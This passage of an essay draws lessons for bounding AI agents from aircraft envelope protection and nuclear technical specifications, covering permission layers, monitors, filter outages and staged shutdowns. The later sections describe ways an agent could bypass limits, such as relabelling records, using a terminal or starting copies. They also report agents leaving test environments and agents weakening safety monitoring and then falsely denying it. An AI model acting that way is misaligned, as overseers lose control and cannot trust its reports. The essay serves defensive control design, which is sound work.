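| Bank | 67 degrees, returning to 33 if the pilot releases the stick |
| Angle of attack | A maximum short of the stall, which depends on the flaps and the Mach number |
| Speed | The nose comes up if the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed, 350 knots or Mach 0.82, by more than a small amount |

The bank limit is consistent with the load limit, because the load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 2.5 at 67 degrees.

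Beyond a first threshold, angle-of-attack protection makes the sidestick control angle of attack directly. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to that threshold, and if the pilot pulls fully back, the angle can rise to the maximum but no further. Another function can apply full engine power as the angle increases. Angle-of-attack protection takes priority over the other protections, so the computers may lower the nose against the pilot's wishes if they calculate that the aircraft is about to stall.

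### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing's 777 leaves the final decision to the pilot. Its software resists steep banks, makes the control column harder to pull back as the aircraft slows towards a stall, and stops the pilot from trimming away that force. A pilot who pulls hard enough can still stall the aircraft, and the software does not cap the load factor.

The argument for hard limits is clearest when a pilot gets a warning of a mountain ahead. An A320 pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. A 777 pilot has to pull hard without going too far, using the instruments and the shaking of the control column to find the limit. Hard limits also help a startled pilot who would otherwise pull too hard.

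The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet after an engine lost power over the Pacific. The crew pulled about 5 g while recovering, well above the load the structure was required to withstand. Parts of the tail came off, but the aircraft landed safely. With a 2.5 g cap, the recovery would have taken longer and used more height. But the A320's bank limit might well have prevented the roll that started the dive.

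The cap also doesn't restrict the pilot at low speed, where the wing stalls before it reaches 2.5 g. At 271 knots, the example airliner, which stalls at 140 knots, could produce 3.75 g, the ultimate load. A pilot who pulled up from level flight at that load would have 2.75 g of upward acceleration instead of 1.5 g, but no certified strength in reserve. Hard limits are the better choice if pilots pull too hard by mistake more often than they need the extra acceleration. That seems likely to me for airliners, although we can't know how often future emergencies will require it.

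### Departing from the rules in an emergency

Reactor staff can sometimes break a written limit legally. Until 1983, US rules did not let them depart from the technical specifications in any circumstances. When the NRC (1982) proposed changing this, it cited the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had needed to isolate the accumulators, the emergency water tanks, to keep their nitrogen out of the core. The technical specifications prohibited this, and nobody had foreseen the need during licensing. The NRC also pointed out that a routine test could fall due during an emergency and distract the crew or take needed equipment out of use.

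The result was 10 CFR 50.54(x), which lets staff take reasonable action that departs from the licence or technical specifications in an emergency, if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. The equivalent rule for plants licensed under Part 53 has the same conditions. It appears in *Facility licensee requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

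At an operating plant, at least a licensed senior operator must approve a decision to depart from a license condition or technical specification, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner in 1982, argued that ordinary reactor operators should not make this decision because they were not trained or tested on the reasons for the specifications.

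The plant does not need the NRC's prior agreement. The NRC thought that requiring agreement would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the agency, perhaps to its staff on site, who were unqualified to judge. Under the proposal, the plant would telephone the NRC beforehand if time allowed. The agency would review the decision afterwards and punish the plant only if its action was unreasonable. The NRC acknowledged that it had given little guidance on how to recognise an emergency that qualified, and asked for comments on this.

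The government has a separate override for national security emergencies. Staff may depart from the specifications when this is immediately needed for national security objectives that the national command authority has designated through the Commission, even if the purpose is not to make the reactor safer. The eCFR includes this power for existing reactors, and its *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* extends it to plants licensed under Part 53.

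US aviation rules give a captain similar authority to break flight rules in an emergency, but an A320's software still enforces its hard limits. The crew can get past them only by disabling equipment that normal law needs, which can remove other protections as well.

At a reactor, the legal override applies to written rules, but nobody can stop a control rod once it is falling. This is acceptable because shutting a reactor down is nearly always safer than continuing to run it. An aircraft's computers have no single action that is as reliably safe, so a pilot has more reason to want an override.

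### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese after take-off from New York and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

The aircraft became slow enough to activate angle-of-attack protection in the last 150 feet. Sullenberger pulled the stick back below 100 feet and held it against the stop in the last 50 feet, trying to flare (raise the nose to soften the landing). The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* explains that the protection inhibited the flare. The aircraft touched down at about 125 knots, with an angle of attack of about 13 degrees.

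The protection let Sullenberger hold the stick fully back without stalling, at a height where recovery from a stall would have been almost impossible. But it also weakened the aircraft's response to the stick, because the software damps changes in pitch near the limit. The nose may therefore rise less than the pilot commands even before the aircraft reaches its maximum angle of attack. Sullenberger later argued that a little more nose-up pitch would have made the impact gentler.

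The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), that pilots would understand this effect better if their training covered it, and recommended that airlines flying Airbus aircraft teach it. A pilot can memorise the limits in the table above without knowing how the aircraft behaves just short of them.

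### Loss-of-control accidents

Airbus's accident statistics divide jet airliners into four generations. The third has electronic displays and navigation computers but no envelope protection. The fourth, which includes the A320 and the 777, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Airbus has reported a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight at least 75% lower for the fourth generation than for the third.

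Envelope protection probably contributed to this large difference, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Fourth-generation aircraft are also newer on average, and they differ in other equipment, in the airlines that fly them and in how those airlines train pilots. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the aircraft that did best.

The generations also don't correspond exactly to whether an aircraft had working protection. Air France 447, an A330 that crashed in 2009 after its computers had dropped the stall protection, counts as a fourth-generation accident. The two 737 MAX crashes count toward an older generation because the MAX lacks full envelope protection, even though MCAS contributed to both. The fourth generation also includes both Airbus and Boeing designs, so its total cannot show whether hard or soft limits work better.

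### When the computers have bad data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The flight-control computers compared angle-of-attack values from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two values jumped, the computers kept using the previous average for 1.2 seconds to avoid responding to a brief disturbance. But if another false value arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it.

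When that happened, the computers calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling. They pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, throwing people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, smaller dive followed within minutes. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Australian investigators called it the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s. They never found what triggered the fault in the unit. Airbus changed how the computers filtered the readings.

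On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on Lufthansa 1829, an A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich, froze in position during the climb. Because their readings agreed, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was the only one still working.

The frozen readings were small enough to look harmless at first. But the angle at which the protection acts falls as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound, and at about 31,000 feet the frozen readings exceeded it. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off, and they had to hold the stick back to stay level. They later switched off part of the air-data system, which took the aircraft out of normal law, and landed safely. Overriding the protection during this fault was possible only because someone worked out which equipment to turn off, and European regulators then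 gave crews a procedure for doing it.

Two-out-of-three voting had discarded the correct reading because ice affected two sensors in the same way. Four sensors would not have solved this if three had frozen. A different kind of measurement might have helped. Engineers can estimate angle of attack from the aircraft's weight, speed and load factor, and compare the estimate with the vane readings.

### The 2025 JetBlue event and the fleet-wide correction

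On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. French investigators wrote in the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while one elevator computer was taking over from another. The autopilot stayed on and corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM* (2025), an unofficial copy of the NTSB's factual report. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue traced the fault to the second elevator aileron computer and replaced it.

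Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The computers at risk ran software version L104. European and US regulators issued emergency directives the same day, 28 November.

Airlines had to replace the affected computers or return them to an earlier version before the next flight, except that they could make up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to a place where the work could be done. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need the change, at three hours' labour each. Worldwide, Airbus counted about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft. ATCNews' *Airbus provides update on deployment of A320 Family precautionary fleet measures* (2025) carried the company's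 report that fewer than 100 still needed the work by 1 December. Airlines could act that quickly partly because an older version was already available.

The official findings are still provisional. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, describes a computer malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's factual report mentions a concern about the software's design, but the investigation is still open. Neither document establishes that radiation caused this event or that envelope protection gave the command. In SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, Belgian solar researchers consider a particle strike the most likely trigger.

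Engineers have known about such strikes for decades and defend against them mainly with redundancy. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, recalls storing three copies of critical data in the A380's landing-gear software, one with every bit reversed, so the program could detect and repair a corrupted copy. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function the other channels did not check, but presents this as a guess.

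In EASA's worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevator could overload the aircraft's structure. The A320's elevator computers also help to enforce the 2.5 g limit, so a fault in one could cause the dangerous movement and affect the protection against it. Airbus reduces this risk by using several computers, each with separate command and monitoring units. A reactor separates control from protection more fully, so its control system can raise the pressure but cannot stop the protection system from dropping the rods.

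False alarms also have different consequences. An unnecessary reactor trip interrupts electricity generation and puts some strain on the equipment, but leaves the reactor in a safe state. The protection on Qantas 72 injured people because it moved the aircraft in response to a danger that did not exist.

### Trained limits and the permission layer

A developer can train an AI model to stay within a limit, or enforce the limit in the software around it. Training usually means rewarding the model for refusing or avoiding certain actions. The same weights then produce the model's actions and enforce the limit on them, so these two functions are even less separate than on an A320. A document that misleads the model about its task may also mislead it about whether the limit applies.

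Trained limits can still prevent harms that nobody could write a rule for. Suppose someone asks an agent to close inactive accounts, and one of them belongs to an employee on parental leave. A well-trained model may flag that account and request confirmation before closing it. The permission layer would allow the closure because the request is valid. However, a developer can measure how often the model flags such cases in tests, but cannot guarantee that it will flag the next one.

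The permission layer can enforce a limit without trusting the model's judgement if the agent cannot change the layer's settings, its records or the information it relies on. Suppose the layer allows unlimited deletions of records labelled "test". An agent that can edit labels could relabel a customer's record and then delete it. The wrong label would give the layer false information, as the frozen sensors did to the flight computers on Lufthansa 1829, but an agent, unlike a sensor, may have a reason to falsify it.

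Developers can also copy the way reactor rods drop when power is lost. They can give the agent a credential that expires after 60 seconds unless a separate monitor renews it. If the monitor crashes, the agent loses access within a minute. Developers then have to make sure that losing access is safe. For a database, they can group related changes into a transaction, which the database undoes unless the agent completes it. For an agent moving files between two systems, they may need a second program to finish or reverse the work.

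Voting works less well for AI monitors than for pressure sensors. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000 and misses one harmful action in ten. At a million harmless actions a day, it would cause 1,000 unnecessary stops. If four independent monitors checked each action and at least two had to flag it to block it, they would cause about six unnecessary stops a day and miss only one harmful action in 270. But if all four were copies of the same model, they might all miss the same one in ten. If the monitors used different methods, such as a fixed rule and a separately trained model, one would be more likely to catch what another missed.

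A developer can make some limits soft by letting a person approve exceptions. During a cyberattack, for example, an agent might need to disable more accounts than its normal limit allows. The agent should not be able to approve its own exceptions, since the limit exists partly in case its judgement is wrong. The conditions in 50.54(x) are a useful starting point. A named person with suitable training approves a specific action for a stated reason, and someone reviews the decision afterwards.

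Approvals have to be rare for this to work. If one action in 1,000 needs approval, an agent service that performs a million actions a day creates 1,000 requests. At two minutes each, they take 33 hours of staff time a day. Staff under that pressure will probably start approving requests without reading them.

### Permitted actions with harmful results

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 deliberately flew an A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft's envelope protection did not stop the descent because the aircraft stayed within its limits on angle of attack, bank and load factor, and the system did not restrict where it could fly.

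A permission layer has the same weakness. If it allows an agent to send emails but not make payments, the agent can email an employee and persuade them to make a payment. If it lets an agent propose software changes but not run them on customers' machines, and an automatic process later installs those changes, any harmful code in them runs with that process's permissions. In both cases the layer enforces its rule correctly, but a person or program later takes the harmful action.

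Developers can bound some of these results by extending the limits to the next step. They can require a second person to approve payments no matter who requests them, or run new software with few permissions until someone has reviewed it. But they have to know what the next step is. An agent's advice to a company's directors may influence decisions for years, and limiting the number of messages would not help anyone judge whether the advice was good.

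### Every route to the limited action

A layer also fails if the agent can get the same result without going through it. A terminal is especially hard to cover because it can run almost any program. If the layer blocks the usual command for deleting a file, the agent can write a short program that deletes the file, or erase its contents. A list of forbidden commands would never be complete. It is safer to run the terminal under an account that cannot change the protected files, so that the operating system blocks every method.

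The limit of 10,000 deletions a day has the same requirement. If the developer puts the counter in the agent's own database tool, it will miss deletions made through any other tool with access to the database. A counter in front of the database covers both tools, provided that nothing can reach the database without going through it. The counter must also keep one total for all copies of the agent. Otherwise, an agent that can start ten copies could delete 100,000 records a day while each copy stayed within its limit.

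In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents had left the test environments meant to contain them. A developer who claims that a permission layer enforces a limit therefore has to account for every tool, credential, network connection and other agent that could let an agent bypass it. This is feasible for an agent on an isolated machine with one database and no internet access. Probably no one could list every route on an employee's laptop with saved passwords, a browser and a company chat account, so the developer should not claim a hard limit in that case.

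## What must be done when a safeguard is out of service

A reactor can run normally while one of its emergency generators is broken, and an AI agent can keep working after the program that monitors it has crashed. Someone has to decide whether to stop and, if not, how long the repair may take. A nuclear plant's licence sets out most of these decisions in advance. Few proposals for bounding AI mention this part of the nuclear precedent.

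### One diesel generator out of service

In the NRC's 2021 template for Westinghouse plants, each LCO comes with a table. The first column describes what is wrong, the second lists the required actions, and the third gives the completion time for each action. The LCO on electrical power requires two separate connections to the grid and two emergency diesel generators whenever the reactor is running or still hot. If one diesel is out of service, these entries apply:

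| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One diesel generator out of service | Check that the grid connections are live and correctly switched | 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| | If equipment relies on the broken diesel and its duplicate is also out of service, declare that equipment out of service too | 4 hours from finding the combination |
| | Establish that the other diesel does not share the fault, or start it to make sure it works | 24 hours |
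| | Return the broken diesel to service | 72 hours |
| Any of these not done in time | Shut the reactor down | 6 hours |
| | Cool it below 350 °F | 12 hours |

If operators find at 8:00 on Monday that a diesel generator will not start, they must check the grid connections by 9:00. By 8:00 on Tuesday they must know whether the other diesel has the same problem, such as contaminated fuel. If the first diesel is still broken at 8:00 on Thursday, they have until 14:00 to shut the reactor down and until 20:00 to cool it below 350 °F. Each plant's licence sets its own figures, so the Union of Concerned Scientists' example plant had seven days for the repair.

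The fewer power sources remain, the less time the operators have. If both grid connections are lost, they have 24 hours to restore one. They have 12 hours if one connection and one diesel generator are lost, and two hours if both diesels are lost. If three of the four sources are out, they must start preparing to shut down within an hour.

Completion times for other problems range from minutes to weeks. If a shut-down reactor is too close to restarting, operators have 15 minutes to start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons. If the stock of diesel fuel falls below seven days' supply but stays above six, they have 48 hours to top it up. If the core's measured reactivity differs from the prediction by more than 1%, engineers have seven days to re-examine the safety analysis and decide whether the reactor may keep running. This last deadline applies even if no equipment is broken, because the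 reactor no longer matches the calculations that justified its limits.

Operators also need to know what counts as "out of service". Under the definition in the NRC's 1980 letter, a pump is operable only if it can do its job and everything it depends on, such as power, cooling water and lubrication, also works. A pump in perfect condition therefore counts as out of service if it has no cooling water.

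### The default shutdown rule

According to the 1980 letter, there are too many combinations of failures for any table to list. Technical specifications therefore include a default rule, LCO 3.0.3, for situations the tables do not cover. It also applies when operators have missed a completion time and the table gives no further instruction. Operators must begin acting within one hour, shut the reactor down within seven hours, cool it below 350 °F within 13, and reach cold shutdown, at or below 200 °F, within 37. All four times run from the same starting point.

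Operators use the first hour to prepare. According to *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, which explains the reasons for these rules in the US EPR reactor design, they spend part of that hour coordinating with the grid dispatcher, who has to replace the lost electricity. The later stages are slow enough to avoid straining hot metal by cooling it too fast. Operators who finish one stage early may use the saved time on the next.

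Shutting down the reactor is not always the right response. The same document gives the example of low water in the used-fuel pool while workers are moving fuel there. Stopping the reactor would not make the pool safer, so the required action is to stop moving fuel.

Cold shutdown is not always the safest state, either. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* describes a change that lets boiling-water reactors stay hot after many kinds of equipment failure. In the Westinghouse template, the table for a broken diesel generator also ends with the reactor shut down but still hot. A hot plant can use its own steam to drive a cooling pump, which helps when electricity is short.

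### Why a plant may keep running

A plant with one working diesel has lost its protection against a single failure, and the NRC lets it keep running because the repair time is short. If the plant loses the grid once in 30 years on average, the chance of losing it in a 72-hour period is about 1 in 3,650. If the remaining diesel fails to start once in 50 attempts, the chance of losing both the grid and the diesel in that period is about 1 in 180,000. Even then, batteries and steam-driven pumps would give the operators some time to restore power.

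An immediate shutdown has its own risks. It disturbs a plant that was running steadily and removes a large generator from the grid, which the plant relies on more heavily while its backup diesel is out of service. If a mechanic can fix the diesel in a few hours, waiting is probably safer.

A plant still may not neglect its equipment. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Availability of Electric Power Sources* (1974) already allowed unrestricted operation only while the plant met its limiting condition for operation (LCO). Operators may deliberately take a diesel generator out of service for a test or maintenance, but the US EPR document prohibits doing so merely for operational convenience. A plant that has shut down must also repair the generator before it restarts, because the Westinghouse template does not let operators use a risk assessment to justify starting up without it.

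Completion times are firm, but the regulator can extend them. In early 1990 a plant's operator had to ask for more time to repair the air system that starts one of the plant's diesels and then to test the engine. The NRC's *Grants enforcement discretion extending outage time for 40 h to complete repair* records that the agency allowed another 40 hours.

### Calculating the allowed time

The fixed completion times come from experience, some knowledge of risk, and engineering judgement. A plant with a good enough probabilistic risk assessment can get permission to calculate a longer time for the equipment actually out of service. The method, from the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide NEI 06-09, starts with the plant's core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year. This frequency rises while a safeguard is missing. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CRM Tutorial*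 (2026) multiplies the increase by the length of the outage to get the added probability of core damage. Turning this round gives the allowed time:

allowed time = risk budget / added core-damage frequency

According to the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, the budget is a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage. If a missing diesel adds 1 in 5,000 per year to the core-damage frequency, the plant may run without it for

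0.00001 / 0.0002 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

The plant does a second calculation for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early, with a budget of one in a million, and uses whichever time is shorter. If operators expect to use more than a tenth of either budget, they must take extra measures, such as postponing other risky work. In this example, a tenth of the core damage budget is used up after about 44 hours.

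Another failure shortens the remaining time. If a pump breaks after five days and the added frequency triples, those five days have used about 27% of the budget, and the rest will last only 4.4 more days. Operators must redo the calculation within 12 hours of such a change, or within the fixed completion time if that is shorter.

The method caps every calculated time at 30 days, so a safeguard whose absence adds 1 in 20,000 per year to the core-damage frequency gets 30 days, although the formula gives 73. Operators may not deliberately put the plant into a state where its total core-damage frequency is above 1 in 1,000 per year. They also may not use a calculated time once the plant has completely lost the safety function, for example because both diesels are broken. If the fixed time runs out before they know whether a fault also affects the duplicate equipment, they must include the higher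 chance of a shared failure in the calculation or take steps to protect the duplicate.

Calculating how long a safeguard may stay out of service requires a risk model that describes the current plant. The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania got permission to use calculated times in 2020, then won approval to replace several older protection systems with one digital system. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time (RICT)* (2026) explains that the plant returned to fixed times for some of this equipment until engineers had updated the design and the risk model. In July 2026 the company asked to use calculated times again, except for four functions that the risk model does not include. A fixed time is a sensible fallback when nobody can calculate the risk, which would be the case for most of an AI developer's safeguards.

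### Three Mile Island's closed valves

Completion times start when somebody finds the problem. At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally supply water to the steam generators stopped. Three emergency pumps started automatically, but their water could not reach the steam generators because two valves in the pipes were closed. An operator noticed the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them.

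Staff had closed the valves two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought staff might never have reopened them, but could not rule out that someone closed them later. With both valves closed, the plant did not meet its LCO on emergency water, and staff should have reopened them at once or shut down the reactor. If the valves had been closed since the test, the reactor ran for about 42 hours in breach of its licence without anyone knowing. NRC investigators also found that the test procedure required staff to close both valves together, which breached the LCO each time.

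The control room had a light for each valve, but a maintenance tag hanging from another control covered one of the lights. The commission concluded that the eight-minute delay did not significantly affect the outcome. The stuck relief valve and the operators' response to it mattered far more, but the closed valves distracted the operators at the start of the accident.

About a year later, the NRC asked plants in a 1980 letter to check their logs as soon as they found equipment out of service, and again before they took any more out. These checks would help a shift that knew one diesel generator was broken avoid working on the other. They would not have revealed the closed valves if the log recorded them as open, so someone had to look at the valves or measure the flow of water.

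### Aircraft that leave with broken equipment

Airlines have a similar system, the minimum equipment list. Regulators approve a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter. The list names the equipment that may be broken when an aircraft departs and the conditions under which it may depart. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work.

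Each item falls into one of four repair categories under the US system:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Stated in the entry for that item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The limits for the last three categories are in calendar days, excluding the day the fault is recorded. Category B is therefore close to the 72 hours allowed for a diesel generator.

Many entries also restrict the flight. An aircraft may typically leave with a broken weather radar only if forecasts show that it can avoid thunderstorms, and one with faulty ice protection may have to stay out of icing conditions. The airline can keep flying the aircraft, but only in conditions that do not require the broken equipment. Similarly, if a filter breaks, an AI developer could disable the features it protected and keep the rest of the service running.

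The list applies before departure. If equipment fails in the air, the crew cannot stop and wait for a repair, so they follow a procedure for that fault and decide whether to continue or land early.

### Air France 447

Airbus designed the flight-control software to lose its protections in stages. The outline for the A330 is as follows:

| Control law | What the sidestick does | Protection that remains |
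|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a load factor or a rate of roll | All the hard limits |
| Alternate | Still requests a load factor, but usually controls roll directly | Load factor; the computers no longer prevent a stall |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces in proportion to the stick | None, although warnings still sound |

These stages exist because a computer with bad data can do harm, as one did on Qantas 72. If the computers have no reliable airspeed reading, they can reasonably stop applying limits that depend on it. But the pilots then lose protection when they also have less information.

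On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings disagreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls went into alternate law. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012.

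The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. He kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft stayed stalled until it hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

In normal law, the computers would have prevented the stall even with the stick fully back. The screen displayed a message that the protections were lost, and the other co-pilot read part of it aloud. But the BEA found that the crew never identified the stall, and that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Nobody knows why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. He may have expected a protection that no longer existed, or he may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

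The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the readings sometimes became valid again and the warning returned.

To handle the original fault, the crew could have simply held the existing pitch and engine power until the speed readings became valid again about a minute later. Someone who takes over from an automatic safeguard needs to know which protections remain and what to do first, and to have practised doing it. A message that a protection is "lost" provides only part of this. An engineer alerted at night that an AI monitor has failed needs the same knowledge and practice.

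### What AI developers publish about failed safeguards

No major AI developer appears to publish a table of this kind for its safeguards. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly deal with which safeguards a model needs before release. System cards, the reports that accompany new models, describe how well those safeguards did in tests, but not how long a model may stay in service if the filter for questions about biological weapons stops working.

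Anthropic's 2024 policy came fairly close to setting a completion time for fixing safeguards. It required the company to show that it would find and fix ways around its safeguards promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in the risk of catastrophe. This is the right criterion, but the policy did not set a number of hours or specify what would happen if the fix was late.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers who sign it to send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the Act, critical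 safety incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring.

These deadlines are for reporting serious events to the authorities. A filter that fails for six hours without causing known harm would probably not trigger them, and neither document sets a time by which the developer must repair it or withdraw the model. Reactor operators also have reporting duties, but those are separate from the time allowed for repair.

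Companies may well have internal rules for outages, and they have a reason to keep some details private, since announcing that a filter is down would invite people to exploit it. But a developer could publish its rules in advance without announcing each outage as it happens, and a regulator could check the logs afterwards.

### Setting a completion time for a filter

A developer can adapt the nuclear formula to an AI filter. If people try to misuse a model ten times a day and the filter blocks nine of those attempts, its failure lets nine more through each day. If the developer will accept one additional successful attempt per outage, the model could keep running without the filter for two hours and 40 minutes. If attackers learn of the failure and make 100 attempts a day, all 100 get through, which is 99 more than before the failure, and the allowed time falls to about 15 minutes.

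These times are much shorter than 72 hours because the filter is in constant use. A plant needs its emergency diesels only if it loses the grid, which may happen once in decades. The diesel calculation also assumes that a broken diesel does not make a loss of the grid more likely, but an attacker can wait for a filter to fail or cause the failure by flooding it with requests.

A single filter also has no backup, so the developer loses the whole function when it fails. In a reactor, such a loss would rule out a calculated completion time. A second filter that works differently would justify a longer completion time, provided that someone promptly checked that the first filter's fault had not affected it too.

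The simplest response is for the software to refuse any request that the filter has not checked. The completion time is then zero, and the rule works even if no one notices the failure. However, a fault in the filter interrupts the service for everyone. That may be acceptable for a system that answers homework questions, but a hospital that relies on the model for urgent work would need a backup.

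Developers also have to choose an action they can finish in time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and returning to the earlier version took about 24 hours. Losing the filter in the example would require a much faster response, such as blocking the affected subjects. Developers could rehearse each option to find out how long it takes.

A developer does not need to know the exact number of misuse attempts to set a time limit on an outage. It can choose a cautious fixed limit, as Limerick did for its new protection system, and lengthen it if evidence supports that. A fixed limit would at least keep engineers from deciding how much longer to wait during an outage, while customers are complaining.

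### Agents that weakened safety monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought the behaviour might be excessive but harmless persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it.

A reactor cannot disable its own diesel generator, and the case for letting a plant run with only one working diesel depends on the fault being unrelated to the danger the diesel guards against. When an AI agent weakens its own monitor, that is evidence that the agent may do something else it should not. Even if the agent meant no harm, its developer should let it run without a fully working monitor for much less time than if the monitor had crashed because of an ordinary software fault, and probably not at all.

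The denial also shows why a developer cannot rely on the agent to report whether its monitor is working. At Three Mile Island, the light showing a closed valve was hidden by accident, but an agent that can change a monitor may also be able to change the log that records the change. A separate program could send the monitor a harmless test action every minute and raise an alarm if the monitor fails to flag it. The agent would need to have no access to that program, and the test actions would have to look like real ones. Otherwise, someone could weaken the monitor and it would still pass the test.

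When one diesel is out of service, operators must find out whether the other has the same fault. The developer should likewise check whether other copies of the agent received the same instruction and changed their own monitoring, because copies of one model are likely to interpret an instruction in similar ways.

After the monitor is restored, someone has to review what the agent did while it was out of service before work resumes. A nuclear plant can return to normal when mechanics repair a diesel generator in time because the reactor has done nothing unusual in the meantime, but an agent could have copied a password or scheduled a program to run later. The review has to use records that the agent could not edit. If no such records exist, the developer may have to replace the agent's credentials and rebuild its working environment from a clean copy.

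### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Whether an agent can stop safely depends on its task. An agent that reads articles and drafts a summary can stop at any moment, and the worst result is an unfinished draft. An agent that stops partway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new booking system could leave some patients in both systems and others in neither.

Stopping an agent can be most dangerous when it has temporarily removed another protection. If the agent turns off an alarm to replace a server and someone then stops the agent, the alarm stays off. Developers can deal with this by giving each temporary change an expiry time, so that the alarm comes back on automatically. Some effects cannot be undone this way. For example, nobody can recall an email that a customer has already read, although a person can send a correction.

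Work may also continue after the agent stops, much as a shut-down reactor still produces heat. The agent may have started other agents, scheduled programs or asked a supplier to deliver something. If every program the agent starts has to use a credential tied to the original task, a developer can revoke all their access at once, but someone still has to contact the supplier about the delivery.

A staged shutdown, like the one in LCO 3.0.3, suits many of these cases. The agent first stops accepting new tasks, then finishes or reverses its current step. Software outside the agent then removes its access and checks for anything still running. For the hospital, each step might move one patient's appointments, and staff could use a record of completed steps to continue by hand. The stages need time limits, since an agent could otherwise keep working indefinitely by reporting that it had nearly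 finished.

The right sequence also depends on why the agent has to stop. If its monitor crashed because a disk was full, letting the agent finish a two-minute step while an engineer watches is probably safer than interrupting it. If the agent disabled the monitor, those two minutes give it another chance to cause harm, so the developer should cut off its access immediately and have people or a separate program repair any unfinished work. These cases need separate entries in the table, with an instruction to assume the worse one when nobody knows the cause.

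The developer can test this before release by interrupting the agent at many points in a copy of the real system and checking what state it leaves behind. If interrupting a task causes serious damage, the developer needs to split it into smaller steps. If that is impossible, the agent should not begin the task while any of its safeguards is out of service.

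## Testing, inspecting and changing an approved envelope

An emergency diesel generator can develop a fault while it stands idle, and the fault can go unnoticed until someone tries to start it. A completion time begins only when staff find the fault, so the licence also sets how often they must check for faults.

### How often to test a safeguard

The NRC's template for Westinghouse plants requires operators to compare the readings of duplicate instruments every 12 hours and start each diesel generator every 31 days. Every 18 months, they must simulate a loss of the grid and check that the emergency equipment responds. They may extend most intervals by a quarter if scheduling is difficult.

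Suppose a pump develops hidden faults at an average rate r, and staff test it at intervals of T. If rT is small, the chance that the pump is broken at a time t after a successful test is about rt. This chance rises steadily from zero to rT, then drops back to zero when the next test reveals any fault and staff repair it. Its average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ rt dt = rT/2

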